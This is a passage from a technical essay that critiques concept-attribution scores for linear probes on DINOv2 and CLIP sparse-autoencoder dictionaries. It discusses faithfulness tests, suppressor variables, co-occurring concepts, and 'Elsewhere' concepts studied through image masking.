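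The same paper also reports the tests on ResNet-50, comparing eight scoring methods on ten ImageNet classes at the outputs of four successive blocks. On average, the methods were more faithful at later blocks, which motivated the paper's focus on the last layer and its theory. These results are now mostly of historical interest because they concern an older type of network and a different kind of dictionary, and because the theorems predict the outcome for a linear readout at the last layer.

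The theorems apply to a linear probe on DINOv2, since the proof needs only a linear readout. Keeping the reconstruction error in the activation doesn't change the drop in the logit, because the error adds the same amount before and after a concept is removed. So a researcher with a dictionary and a probe can calculate, without running an experiment, how removing any set of concepts would change a logit. This is a good reason to prefer the product to TCAV or the plain gradient, but a weaker reason to believe that the highest-scoring concepts are the ones the classifier relies on.

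### A test that the score can't fail

For a linear probe, setting code i to zero lowers the logit by exactly c_i. C-μFidelity compares this drop with the score, which is also c_i, so the correlation is necessarily perfect. It would also be perfect for a probe trained on shuffled labels or a dictionary of random directions.

Two optimal dictionaries can give contradictory accounts of the same activation. Take the activation (0.6, 0.8) and the rabbit weights (2, −1), which give a logit of 0.4. A dictionary with the atoms ears = (1, 0) and snow = (0, 1) assigns codes of 0.6 and 0.8, so ears contribute 1.2 and snow −0.8. A dictionary that contains daylight = (0.6, 0.8) needs only that atom, with a code of 1 and a contribution of 0.4. The first account has a strong cue for rabbit that snow mostly cancels, while the second has one weak cue. Concept deletion can't be used to choose between them,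 because it removes concepts with the dictionary that defined them. An independent test has to change something other than the codes, such as the image.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) make a more general version of this criticism in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI means explainable AI). Researchers often define faithfulness by a procedure, such as removing features and measuring the damage. Wilming and colleagues argue that such a procedure is itself a method of scoring features, so agreement with it shows only that two methods agree.

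### From one image to an average

The theorems apply to the codes of one image, while the reliance score uses expected codes. In the appendix of *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues connect the two by noting that the optimal methods become proportional to E(Z)W′ when aggregated across tokens. This is true, but averaging can reverse the ranking of two concepts.

Suppose that two concepts, "carrot" and "soft light", each have an alignment of 1 with rabbit. Carrot has a code of 10 on one rabbit image in 20 and 0 on the rest, so its expected code is 0.5. Soft light has a code of 0.6 on every rabbit image, so the reliance score ranks it first. Suppose also that the rabbit logit leads the next class's logit by 3 on every rabbit image, and that neither concept affects the next class's logit. Removing soft light lowers the rabbit logit by only 0.6 and changes no predictions, whereas removing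 carrot lowers it by 10 wherever carrot is present, which changes the prediction on 5% of rabbit images.

If the researcher has to remove concepts in the same order on all images, ranking them by the average score E(Z)W′ still gives the lowest average logit at each step, by the same argument as before. Choosing the order separately for each image can lower the average logit further. Removing the top concept of the average ranking lowers the rabbit logit by 0.6 on average, while removing each image's own top concept (carrot on one image in 20, soft light on the rest) lowers it by an average of (10 + 19 × 0.6)/20 = 1.07.

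A score based on the root mean square of the codes would put carrot far ahead, at 2.24 to 0.6. Such a score gives more weight to large and rare effects, but it isn't a better measure in general. The choice of score could matter a lot for DINOv2, where rare concepts tend to have large codes.

### Concepts that act like a constant

If soft light has the same code on images of every other class too, it works like the probe's constant b_j, as daylight did in the earlier example. Subtracting 0.6 units of soft light from every activation and adding 0.6 to the rabbit constant would leave all rabbit logits unchanged but lower soft light's score from 0.6 to zero. The constants of the other classes would need their own adjustments. DINOv2's positional concepts are active on all images, so part of their scores may come from this effect.

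The reference of zero comes from the tests, which delete a concept by setting its code to zero. A researcher could just as well replace the code with its average over the dataset. The proofs go through without any other change, and the optimal score becomes

(z_i − E(Z_i)) · W′_ij

Under this test the original score is no longer optimal, so "optimal" always means optimal for a particular way of removing concepts.

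Averaged over rabbit images, this centred score is the earlier rabbit-image score minus the all-image score. If carrot has an expected code of 0.01 over the whole dataset, it now scores 0.49 and soft light scores zero. This works for one class at a time, but over the whole dataset every concept averages zero because deviations from a mean cancel. A single score for all images requires a measure of spread instead, such as the absolute alignment times the standard deviation of the code.

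Centring also has a drawback. The centred score omits the effect of removing soft light entirely, which would lower the rabbit logit by 0.6. That could change a close decision, so in that sense the probe does use soft light. The justification for omitting this effect is that real images never lack soft light.

Evidence from pixel-level studies suggests that measured importance can depend heavily on such choices. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a set of pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version clearly learned to use the watermark. Their ability to separate the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92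 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer went with dogs.

Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, nevertheless gave the watermark high importance in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in measured importance, while its link to the class during training explained at most 3%. The watermark also received much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. These results are for pixels in deep networks, where gradients are noisy, so the figures don't carry over to concept codes and linear probes. But multiplying by a concept code has the same weakness in principle, because the result depends on where the code's zero is set.

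### Concepts that cancel noise

A probe may also give a large weight to a concept that has nothing to do with the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example from brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel picks up the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d, and another picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who assumed that a large weight means a channel carries the signal would be wrong about x₂.

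Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, and its weight can be the larger of the two. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

For a visual version, suppose that half of the images show rabbits. The code of a "fur" concept equals the picture's brightness, plus 1 if there is a rabbit. The code of a "brightness" concept equals the brightness alone, which averages 3 with or without rabbits. The best probe for rabbits subtracts the brightness code from the fur code. On rabbit images, fur then contributes 4 on average and brightness contributes −3. Brightness looks like strong evidence against rabbits, although pictures with rabbits are on average as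 bright as those without.

The probe relies on brightness if reliance means that changing the concept changes the output. In the simplest version of the example, where the signal is +1 or −1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the two channels together classify every case correctly, and the first alone gets about 84% right. Wilming and colleagues instead define a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the class. Many popular methods fail by that standard. On a two-channel problem of this kind, the gradient, integrated gradients, the common attribution method SHAP and a simple deletion test all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had earlier found that many methods did poorly on synthetic data with suppressors, and *Explainable AI needs formalization*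 (2024) calls such methods "suppressor attributors".

I think of these as two definitions that license different conclusions.

 Taking brightness away would damage the classifier, but a bright picture is no evidence against a rabbit.

Haufe and colleagues recommend looking at a classifier's activation pattern in place of its weights. In the simplest case, the pattern is the covariance of each channel with the classifier's output. For x₂ this is the covariance of the heartbeat with the signal, which is zero. The same calculation works for concepts, but it makes the opposite mistake. Suppose that a "hutch wire" concept has a code of 0.8 on rabbit images and zero on others, and that the probe's alignment with it is zero. Its code still goes up and down with the rabbit logit:

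| Concept | Alignment | Score, rabbit images | Centred score, rabbit images | Covariance with rabbit logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Brightness | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hutch wire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Only fur, which both carries information about the class and moves the logit, has a non-zero centred score. The covariance also picks out informative concepts that the probe ignores, and the ordinary score also picks out concepts that move the logit but carry no information about the class. Wilming and colleagues found something similar in their two-channel problem, where a score equal to a feature's weight times its correlation with the class was exactly zero for the suppressor.

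Whether suppressors show up in concept scores depends on the dictionary. In the recordings, the signal appears in the two channels as (1, 0) and the heartbeat as (1, 1). A dictionary with atoms in these two directions gives the heartbeat an alignment of 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the suppressor doesn't show up in the scores. A dictionary with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct the same data but gives the second atom an alignment of −1. Sparsity favours the first dictionary, which needs one atom instead of two when only the heartbeat is present, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained dictionary separates signal from noise.

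TCAV is more exposed because its concept directions are themselves classifier weights. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared these directions with patterns. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern amounts to the difference between the average activations with and without it. In a two-dimensional test with a model that ignored the concept, the pattern correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but the sensitivity along the weight vector depended on the angle of the noise. They also tested three networks trained on synthetic birds, where a single body part defined each class. Patterns gave perfect TCAV scores for all three networks, while weight vectors did so for only one. Weight vectors were still better at detecting whether a concept was present.

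How often suppressors matter in real image classifiers is an open question. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, half of the cat images and half of the dog images had a watermark. The watermark could have acted as a suppressor, since a good model might learn to subtract it from the animal underneath. But its measured importance changed little with the training condition, so suppression wasn't the main cause of that importance.

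### Concepts that occur together

When two concepts nearly always appear together, the training images don't determine how much weight each should get. Suppose that ears have a code of 1 and whiskers a code of 1.1 on every rabbit image in the training set, and that their atoms are the two coordinate axes. The rabbit logit is 2 whenever

(alignment of ears) + 1.1 × (alignment of whiskers) = 2

and infinitely many pairs of alignments satisfy this. The choice then depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers commonly add during training. Among the pairs that give a logit of 2, a penalty on the sum of squared weights selects alignments of about 0.9 and 1.0. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights selects 0 and 1.8:

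| Penalty | Contribution of ears | Contribution of whiskers | Rabbit logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Absolute weights | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The score describes both probes correctly, because they are different classifiers. In a picture of a rabbit with hidden whiskers, the ears would still add 0.9 to the first probe's logit and nothing to the second's. But the second probe doesn't show that ears are useless for recognising rabbits from DINOv2's activations. Pahde and colleagues note that the weight vectors of concept classifiers are sensitive to the strength of regularisation and to the random seed, particularly when data are scarce. An ImageNet probe has far more data, but more pictures don't help if the two concepts always appear together in them.

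Atoms that point in similar directions cause a related problem, even if their concepts rarely occur together. If a class's weight vector points along one atom and has an alignment of 2 with it, another atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the first automatically has an alignment of 1.6. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions far from perpendicular. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that the 100 most important concepts for a task resemble each other more than randomly chosen concepts do. The selection itself may explain part of this, since atoms that align with the same weights tend to point in similar directions.

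Redundant concepts can also look unnecessary when they are removed one at a time. If the rabbit logit leads the next class by 1.5, the first probe in the table still predicts "rabbit" when either ears or whiskers is removed, but not when both are. Adding the scores of concepts that occur together avoids this error. It also removes the disagreement between the two probes, because ears and whiskers together contribute 2 in each.

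## Reading a trained dictionary: what DINOv2's classifier recruits

*Into the Rabbit Hull* applies the reliance score to a real network, DINOv2. Fel and colleagues learned one dictionary of 32,000 concepts for it and ranked the concepts for three linear probes. One probe identifies the object in an image (classification), one labels each part of a scene (segmentation), and one estimates how far away things are (depth). They say that a task "recruits" the concepts that score high for it.

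### Building the dictionary

Fel and colleagues ran 1.4 million ImageNet images through the base-size DINOv2 with four registers, producing about 365 million tokens. The sparse autoencoder represents each token with an average of eight of its 32,000 concepts. The number varies by token because the selection method, BatchTopK, keeps the largest codes across a whole batch of tokens. The average concept is therefore active on one token in 4,000, and a single image has about 2,100 active codes. Training took 50 passes through the data and reached the R² of more than 88% mentioned earlier.

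An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives unstable results because it can place its atoms anywhere. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. They paired atoms across runs to maximize the average cosine similarity, which still reached only about 0.5. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where its match had a cosine similarity of 0.58. A ranking of concepts from a single run is therefore unreliable, since it can change with the random seed.

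Their remedy was to build the atoms out of real activations. For the 32,000-concept dictionary, Fel and colleagues grouped the tokens into 128,000 clusters and took the centre of each, its centroid. Every atom is a weighted average of these centroids, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. (In geometric terms, the atoms lie in the convex hull of the centroids.) With c_m for centroid m and S_im for its weight in atom i,

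d_i = Σ_m S_im c_m

Taking the inner product of both sides with the weight vector of class j gives

d_i · w_j = Σ_m S_im (c_m · w_j)

An atom's alignment with a class is thus a weighted average of the centroids' alignments. Rescaling the atom to length one changes the size of this average but not its sign, so an atom can count as evidence for "rabbit" only if at least one of the centroids it averages does too. This isn't guaranteed for an unconstrained atom, which may point in a direction where no real token lies. In the conference version, Fel and colleagues write that they used a relaxed variant that lets atoms lie slightly outside the hull, which slightly weakens the guarantee.

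People assign labels such as "border" or "shadow" by looking at pictures. For their online viewer, Fel and colleagues take the images on which a concept is most active and alter the pixels in 1,024 small steps to increase its activation. The viewer also shows which tokens the concept is active on. The labels don't affect the scores, but any description of what a task recruits depends on them.

### Why classification recruits so many concepts

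The three tasks differ in what they recruit and in how many outputs their probes have:

| | Classification | Segmentation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for the task | ImageNet | ADE20K (scenes) | NYU (indoor scenes) |
| Outputs of the probe | 1,000 classes | 150 classes | 256 depth ranges |
| Share of the dictionary recruited | Largest | Smaller | Smallest |
| Top 500 atoms, drawn in two dimensions | Scattered | An arc | Two clusters |
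| Typical top concepts | Objects, their parts, Elsewhere concepts | Object borders | Perspective, shadows, changes in texture |

On a two-dimensional map that places similar atoms close together, the concepts used for classification spread over much of the dictionary. Those used for the other two tasks come from smaller areas, often with little overlap. Fel and colleagues show this in plots of the scores but don't quantify it, for example by giving the percentage of concepts above some threshold.

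Fel and colleagues suggest that classification probably uses a wider range of atoms because its probe has a higher rank. The breadth may therefore not mean that recognising objects takes more varied evidence than finding edges or judging distance. The rank of a probe is the number of independent directions that its weight vectors span. Any atom perpendicular to all of them scores zero for every output. The segmentation probe has 150 weight vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, so at least 618 dimensions have no effect on its output, and a randomly placed atom would have only about 20% of its squared length in the dimensions that do. The 1,000 weight vectors of the classification probe can span the whole space, so hardly any atom is perpendicular to all of them.

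Fel and colleagues found that depth recruits fewer concepts than segmentation, although by this count it should recruit more, because 256 weight vectors can span more dimensions than 150. The likely reason is that depth ranges are ordered. Neighbouring ranges, such as 2.0 and 2.1 metres, need similar weights, so the 256 vectors may lie close to a much lower-dimensional space. The number of outputs is only an upper limit on the rank, so it would help to know the singular values of the three weight matrices.

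The comparison also favours classification because the dictionary was learned from ImageNet pictures, which the classification task uses too. A dictionary learned from photographs of rooms would presumably have more atoms for walls and floors, and fewer for breeds of dog. The rule for combining a concept's class scores, which is unspecified, may also favour classification. If it takes the largest score, each concept has 1,000 chances to score highly in classification but only 150 in segmentation.

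The breadth may therefore depend as much on the list of labels as on how DINOv2 recognises objects. Training a second classification probe on only 150 ImageNet classes would test this with little compute. If that probe recruited about as many concepts as the segmentation probe, the number of classes would explain most of the difference.

### Top concepts for individual classes

The highest-scoring concepts for a class typically include one for the object or one of its parts. They also tend to include an Elsewhere concept, which is active on tokens away from the object, but only when the object is in the image.

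It is hard to tell how common this combination is, because neither the paper by Fel and colleagues nor their blog post gives a count. The paper refers to "a wide range of ImageNet classes" in the text and to "several" in a figure caption, with rabbit, fox and cat as the examples, while the blog post refers to each ImageNet class. The combination would be a general fact about the classifier if it appeared in 900 of the 1,000 classes, but might be a peculiarity of animal pictures if it appeared in only 50.

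The paper also doesn't report the classifier's accuracy without its recruited concepts. As the carrot example showed, we can't tell from the scores alone how many predictions would change. Removing the top 100 concepts might greatly reduce accuracy, or it might barely matter because thousands of weaker concepts carry the same information. The second outcome is a serious possibility because classification recruits so much of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues call their evidence observational and specific to this model, and they describe all their conclusions as conditional on the dictionary, the probes and the datasets.

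### Do recruited concepts belong together?

The 100 highest-scoring concepts for a task resemble each other more than concepts in general do. Fel and colleagues also examined how many dimensions each set of 100 atoms takes up, using singular values, which measure how much of the set lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. For two atoms of length one with cosine similarity c, the squared singular values are 1 + c and 1 − c. Both are 1 when the atoms are perpendicular, but a similarity of 0.8 gives 1.8 and 0.2 because the atoms lie mostly along one direction. For all three tasks, the values fell faster than for random sets of atoms, and they fell fastest for segmentation and depth. Fel and colleagues conclude that each task uses a low-dimensional "functional subspace" of the dictionary.

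This conclusion needs some qualification for classification. A list of 100 concepts can't contain a separate one for each of 1,000 classes, so it leaves out most of what the probe uses to tell classes apart. When Fel and colleagues plotted the top 500 concepts in two dimensions, the segmentation concepts traced an arc and the depth concepts formed two clusters, but the classification concepts were broadly scattered. In that plot, the classification concepts looked little different from a random set of 500, which also showed no structure.

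Selection by alignment could produce some of this similarity by itself, and a short calculation shows how much. Take two atoms of length one that both have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the same weight vector. Each consists of a shared part along the weight vector and a remainder perpendicular to it:

d₁ = 0.5 ŵ + √0.75 u₁

d₂ = 0.5 ŵ + √0.75 u₂

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length one, and u₁ and u₂ are the directions of the remainders. Multiplying out gives d₁ · d₂ = 0.25 + 0.75 (u₁ · u₂). If the remainders are unrelated, the second term is zero on average, so the expected similarity is 0.25.

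How much this matters depends on how closely the selected atoms align with the weights. In a dictionary of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the 100 atoms closest to a given weight vector would have an average similarity of only about 0.11 to it, so selection would raise their similarity to each other by about 0.01. Trained atoms aren't random, and some may lie much closer to a class's weights. Fel and colleagues don't report these alignments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

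Selection could also explain why the classification concepts are less concentrated. Choosing atoms for their alignment with one weight vector favors atoms that point in similar directions. This doesn't apply across atoms chosen for different classes, because the classes' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. The effect therefore weakens as a probe's outputs become more varied.

A fair control would apply the same selection to a random direction, taking the 100 atoms that align with it best and measuring their similarity. A control closer to classification would use 1,000 random weight vectors, the real expected codes and the same rule for combining scores. Any similarity among the classifier's atoms beyond the control's level would reflect the task. The paper's baselines, all pairs of atoms and random sets of atoms, don't select atoms by alignment, so they can't show whether the similarity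 comes from the task or from the selection.

The dictionary might also divide one concept among several similar atoms. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that many visual concepts take up a small region of activation space instead of a single direction. They tested this on artificial data made by summing known shapes, such as circles and spheres. An ordinary sparse autoencoder scattered each shape over many atoms, and the best single match recovered about 53% of a shape's variance. Dictionaries made of small groups of directions recovered 93% to 97%. On DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the concepts they found with such groups typically had two to four dimensions.

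If DINOv2's concepts are similar, several entries in a list of recruited concepts could be parts of a single concept. "Rabbit face", for example, might appear as separate atoms for the nose and the eyes. That would inflate both the number of recruited concepts and their similarity. It would also split the face's score among its parts, so a single-atom concept such as a background texture could outrank it.

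Over the whole dictionary, Fel and colleagues found that the geometric similarity of two atoms correlates only weakly (0.28) with how often their concepts are active together. Two recruited concepts can point in nearly the same direction but appear in different images, in which case neither can substitute for the other when one is missing.

### Segmentation and depth as contrasts

For segmentation, all of the top 50 concepts are active along the outlines of objects, which are as varied as animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. The top classification concepts share no such pattern, since some are active on the object and others away from it.

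In the conference version's abstract, Fel and colleagues write that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. The current preprint omits that word, which is more accurate, since 50 concepts are less than 0.2% of the dictionary and the rest also contribute to the logits. The evidence is also visual, but ADE20K includes hand-drawn outlines, so a researcher could measure what share of each concept's activity falls near one.

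The depth analysis involved changing the images. Fel and colleagues applied five manipulations and recorded how the codes of the top 100 depth concepts responded:

- a local median blur, which suppresses shadows
- a blur of the whole image, which removes fine detail
- a high-pass filter, which emphasises geometric patterns
- a soft edge enhancement, which keeps the contours
- a geometric warp, which distorts perspective

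The responses fell into three groups. Some concepts were sensitive to warping and high-pass filtering, and seem to encode perspective. Others reacted mainly to the median blur, as expected of concepts for shadows. A third group reacted to both kinds of blur and seems to encode changes in texture, such as a sharp foreground against a soft background. The three groups match cues that people use to judge distance with one eye. But many concepts had mixed responses, and Fel and colleagues say in the blog post that most did.

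This is better evidence of what the concepts respond to than labels assigned by looking at images, but it doesn't test whether the depth probe depends on them. No comparable analysis sorts the top 100 concepts for classification into families, so the claim that classification uses "objects and parts" is based on examples.

### Concepts tied to particular tokens

Many concepts can appear on any token, but some are confined to a few. To find these, Fel and colleagues averaged each concept's code at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images. They call the result the concept's footprint. If p_t is the share of the footprint at position t, its entropy is

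H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

The entropy is zero for a concept that is only active on one token. It is log 4, or about 1.4, for a concept equally strong on the four registers, and log 261, or about 5.6, for one spread evenly over all tokens. Most concepts have high entropy, though each may be active on only a small part of any one image. A concept for rabbit ears may be active on only three patches of a picture, but rabbits appear in different places, so its average over many pictures is fairly even.

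Only one concept is active exclusively on the class token, and it is active there in every image. Fel and colleagues compare it to an ID or passport that marks the token as the class token. If its code hardly varies across images, it acts like part of the probe's constant term.

Everything else that the dictionary finds in the class token must therefore come from concepts that also occur on patches or registers. This matters because the class token makes up half of the input to the classifier that Fel and colleagues describe. A heat map of a concept covers only the patches, so it can miss the token through which the concept has its largest effect on the logits. (The criterion is strict, though. A concept active on the class token in a million images and on a patch in ten of them would not count as exclusive.)

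The hundreds of register-only concepts encode properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, artistic style, wide-angle lens distortion, or the bright patterns that light makes under water. The classifier doesn't take the registers as input, so finding a motion blur concept there doesn't show that the classifier uses motion blur. Codes are on average larger on the registers and the class token than on patches, which makes an average over all the tokens more misleading.

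Blur may still affect the classification in other ways, such as by weakening the concepts for fur and whiskers. Earlier layers could also pass information about blur from the registers to the class token, but a dictionary for the last layer can't show how that information got there.

The three always-active concepts mentioned earlier, for left, right and bottom, have low codes. That there are only three fits with DINOv2 losing positional detail in its later layers. Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict a token's position from its activation. The classifiers could recover the exact position up to layer 8, after which their accuracy collapsed. In the final layers, the remaining positional information lies close to a plane, with one dimension for horizontal position and one for vertical. Because codes can't be negative, left and right need an atom each, while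 the amount of "bottom" can represent height.

The image classifier can make little use of these three concepts. Its input is the average of the patches, and every image has the same 16-by-16 grid, so the average amounts of "left", "right" and "bottom" should be about the same whether the rabbit sits in a corner or in the middle. The depth probe takes each patch separately, so it can use position. In a photograph of a room, for instance, the bottom is often floor close to the camera.

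## Changing the image: where a concept fires and what makes it fire

For the ImageNet classes rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three highest-scoring concepts in DINOv2 is an Elsewhere concept, which Fel and colleagues summarize as "not the object, but the object exists". In a picture of a rabbit on a lawn, the concept is active across the lawn but not on the rabbit, and it stops being active if the rabbit is removed.

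The reliance score can't reveal this dependence because it starts from the codes and doesn't measure what in the picture produced them. Researchers have to change the picture to find that out.

### Covering random parts of the image

Fel and colleagues did this with RISE, the random-masking method described earlier for codes. Here the masks cover pixels:

1. Cover random parts of the image.
2. Run the masked image through DINOv2 and the sparse autoencoder, and record the concept's code.
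3. Repeat with new masks, for 8,000 passes per explanation.
4. For each region, average the codes from the runs in which that region stayed visible.

For region i, the result is

Γ_i = E[f(x ⊙ m) | m_i = 1]

where x ⊙ m is the image under a random mask m, and f gives the concept's code on it. A concept has a code on every token, so f has to combine them into one number, for example by averaging.

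Suppose an image has four quarters, each visible in half of the runs, and the concept's code is 3 when the rabbit's quarter is visible and 0 otherwise. The rabbit's quarter then gets an average of 3, and the other quarters get 1.5 because the rabbit is also visible in half of the runs that include them. A region with no influence can therefore have a high value, so only the differences between regions matter. These differences shrink when the image contains redundant evidence. If either of two quarters is enough to produce the code of 3, both get 3 and the others get 2.25, which halves the gap.

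In the published examples, the concept was active on tokens away from the animal, but the animal was the region that mattered most. Covering a patch of lawn removes the grass from the image but not the patch's token, and the concept can still be active on that token.

This makes heat maps of recruited concepts easy to misread. Someone checking a rabbit classifier for shortcuts might see a high-scoring concept spread over the grass and conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass. That would be wrong for an Elsewhere concept, whose code should change very little when the grass is covered but disappear when the rabbit is covered. A true grass concept could have almost the same heat map on these pictures, and it would be a real shortcut. A picture of an empty lawn distinguishes the two, because only the grass concept is active there.

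Here, RISE explains the concept's code rather than the classifier's output. But because the probe is linear, multiplying the drop in the average code by the concept's alignment shows how much of the rabbit logit depends on the rabbit through the background tokens.

### Negation or copying?

Fel and colleagues interpret Elsewhere concepts as a learned negation, part of a "fuzzy spatial logic". They also suggest that spreading evidence for the class over the background makes the classifier more robust when the object is partly hidden. The RISE maps don't directly support either claim. They show that the concept's activation depends on the object, which would also be true if attention just copied information about the object into the background tokens.

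There is good evidence that such copying happens. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how closely each patch token resembles the class token, which summarizes the image, in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The closest matches were mostly in the background. Covering the corresponding patches in the input image didn't lower accuracy, even when more than half of the patches were covered, and sometimes raised it slightly. Covering the patches with the *least* similar tokens instead lowered accuracy by up to 60%. The background tokens therefore resembled the class token even though the pixels in their patches hardly affected accuracy.

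Shi and colleagues call this "lazy aggregation". Whole-image labels don't specify where in the image the class information should be, and attention can move it anywhere. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model, the best-matching token fell inside the object's bounding box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so long-range attention also helped the model classify images.

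Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, kept long-range attention but allowed individual attention weights to be exactly zero, which ordinary attention doesn't. In a small model from the first DINO generation, this raised a segmentation score from 42.8 to 48.8 and left ImageNet accuracy about the same. The result fits the idea that ordinary attention spreads more information than recognition needs, but it comes from one small architecture and doesn't measure copying directly.

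Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, training linear classifiers to predict the attributes of one part of a bird, such as its wings, from the tokens of another part. With DINOv3, tokens from the wrong part predicted the attributes almost as well as tokens from the right one. Some of this could reflect real correlations, since a bird with a black head may well have black wings. The researchers therefore compared two ways of isolating a part. In late masking, the network processes the whole image before the researchers select the part's tokens. In early masking, the part's tokens can't exchange information with the rest of the image. Early masking substantially reduced the leakage between parts, so much of it came from attention.

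Copying alone doesn't explain why the Elsewhere concept is missing on the rabbit itself, but the dictionary might, because it can use only a few atoms for each token. On a lawn token, the information "this image contains a rabbit" may need an atom of its own. On the rabbit's face, the atoms for face and fur may already point partly in that direction, leaving little for the Elsewhere atom to reconstruct. The autoencoder would then have created the gap over the rabbit in the heat map, even if DINOv2 had copied the information to every token.

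Several experiments can't distinguish between these accounts. Under either account, blocking all attention from the rabbit to the lawn should remove the concept, because the lawn tokens would have no other way to receive the information. Pasting a second rabbit onto the lawn should also create a second hole under both.

A better test would be to subtract the contributions of the rabbit's own concepts from the tokens on the rabbit and encode what is left. If DINOv2 copies the same information everywhere, the Elsewhere concept should then appear on the rabbit about as strongly as on the lawn. If the network computes a negation, the concept's code on the rabbit should stay near zero. The autoencoder was not trained on such remainders, so the test would need a control in which the researcher subtracts the main concepts of the lawn tokens in the same way.

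Averaging the patch tokens discards their positions, so the "not here" part of the concept may not matter much to the image classifier. The average still depends on how many patches the concept is active on. An Elsewhere concept with a code of 1 on 200 of the 256 patches has an average code of 0.78. If the rabbit leaves only 50 patches of background, the average drops to 0.20. The concept's contribution through the patch average would then be smallest in close-ups, where the rabbit is easiest to see.

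The claim that the Elsewhere concept adds robustness to occlusion needs its own experiment. A fully hidden rabbit can't activate the concept, so the benefit is limited to partly hidden ones. A benefit is plausible in those cases because a single visible ear might keep the concept active across the whole lawn. But all of those background tokens would depend on the same ear, so they wouldn't provide independent evidence of a rabbit. Researchers could cover a growing share of the rabbit and compare how quickly the codes of the Elsewhere concept and the rabbit's own concepts fall. The Elsewhere concept adds robustness only if its code falls more slowly.

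### The same gap in CLIP

Elsewhere concepts are an extreme case of a broader problem, which is that the patch where a concept is most active may not contain what activates it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a large CLIP model and traced concept codes back to the input patches. One concept, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The tracing method attributed this activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the concept was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

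To check their method, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches one at a time, in order of importance. Patches chosen by tracing restored a concept's code faster than the most active patches did. This shows that the traced patches are enough to produce much of the code, but not that the code requires them.

Most CLIP concepts didn't have this problem. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 concepts in each layer by hand and looked for those whose most active patches didn't match their traced causes. Before layer 9, such concepts were rare and all involved the class token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With a sample of 100, the true share in that layer could be from about 9% to 22%, and the judgement was subjective.

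*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) extended this work and described a concept that was hard to interpret from its activity alone, because its most active patches seemed arbitrary. The traced evidence was three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The concept seems to stand for "three", which has no natural location in an image. The paper calls the traced patches "attributional evidence", a more cautious term than the 2025 paper's "causes".

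In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) asked how much of the image a concept draws on, which they call its information scope. They took two crops of the same picture, one shifted from the other by one patch in each direction. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their grid positions differ, as do the patches along the edges. If a concept depends on local content, its activity should stay on the same patches.

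The Contextual Dependency Score measures how far the activity moves. For each of the five images on which a concept is most active, Ro and colleagues turned the concept's codes on the shared patches into two maps, each summing to one. They then computed the earth mover's distance between the maps, which is the least average distance the activity must travel to turn one into the other. The score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, averaged over the five images.

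In all three CLIP models, most concepts had low scores, but a separate group, 15% to 32% of the dictionary depending on the model, had high ones. In the two models with standard-resolution input, the high-scoring concepts were active mainly on the outlier tokens, which have unusually long vectors. The locations of these tokens changed markedly when the crop moved by a single patch.

Ro and colleagues also removed each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on the results:

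| CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy, original | Without high-scoring concepts | Without low-scoring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| L/14 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| L/14, larger input | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

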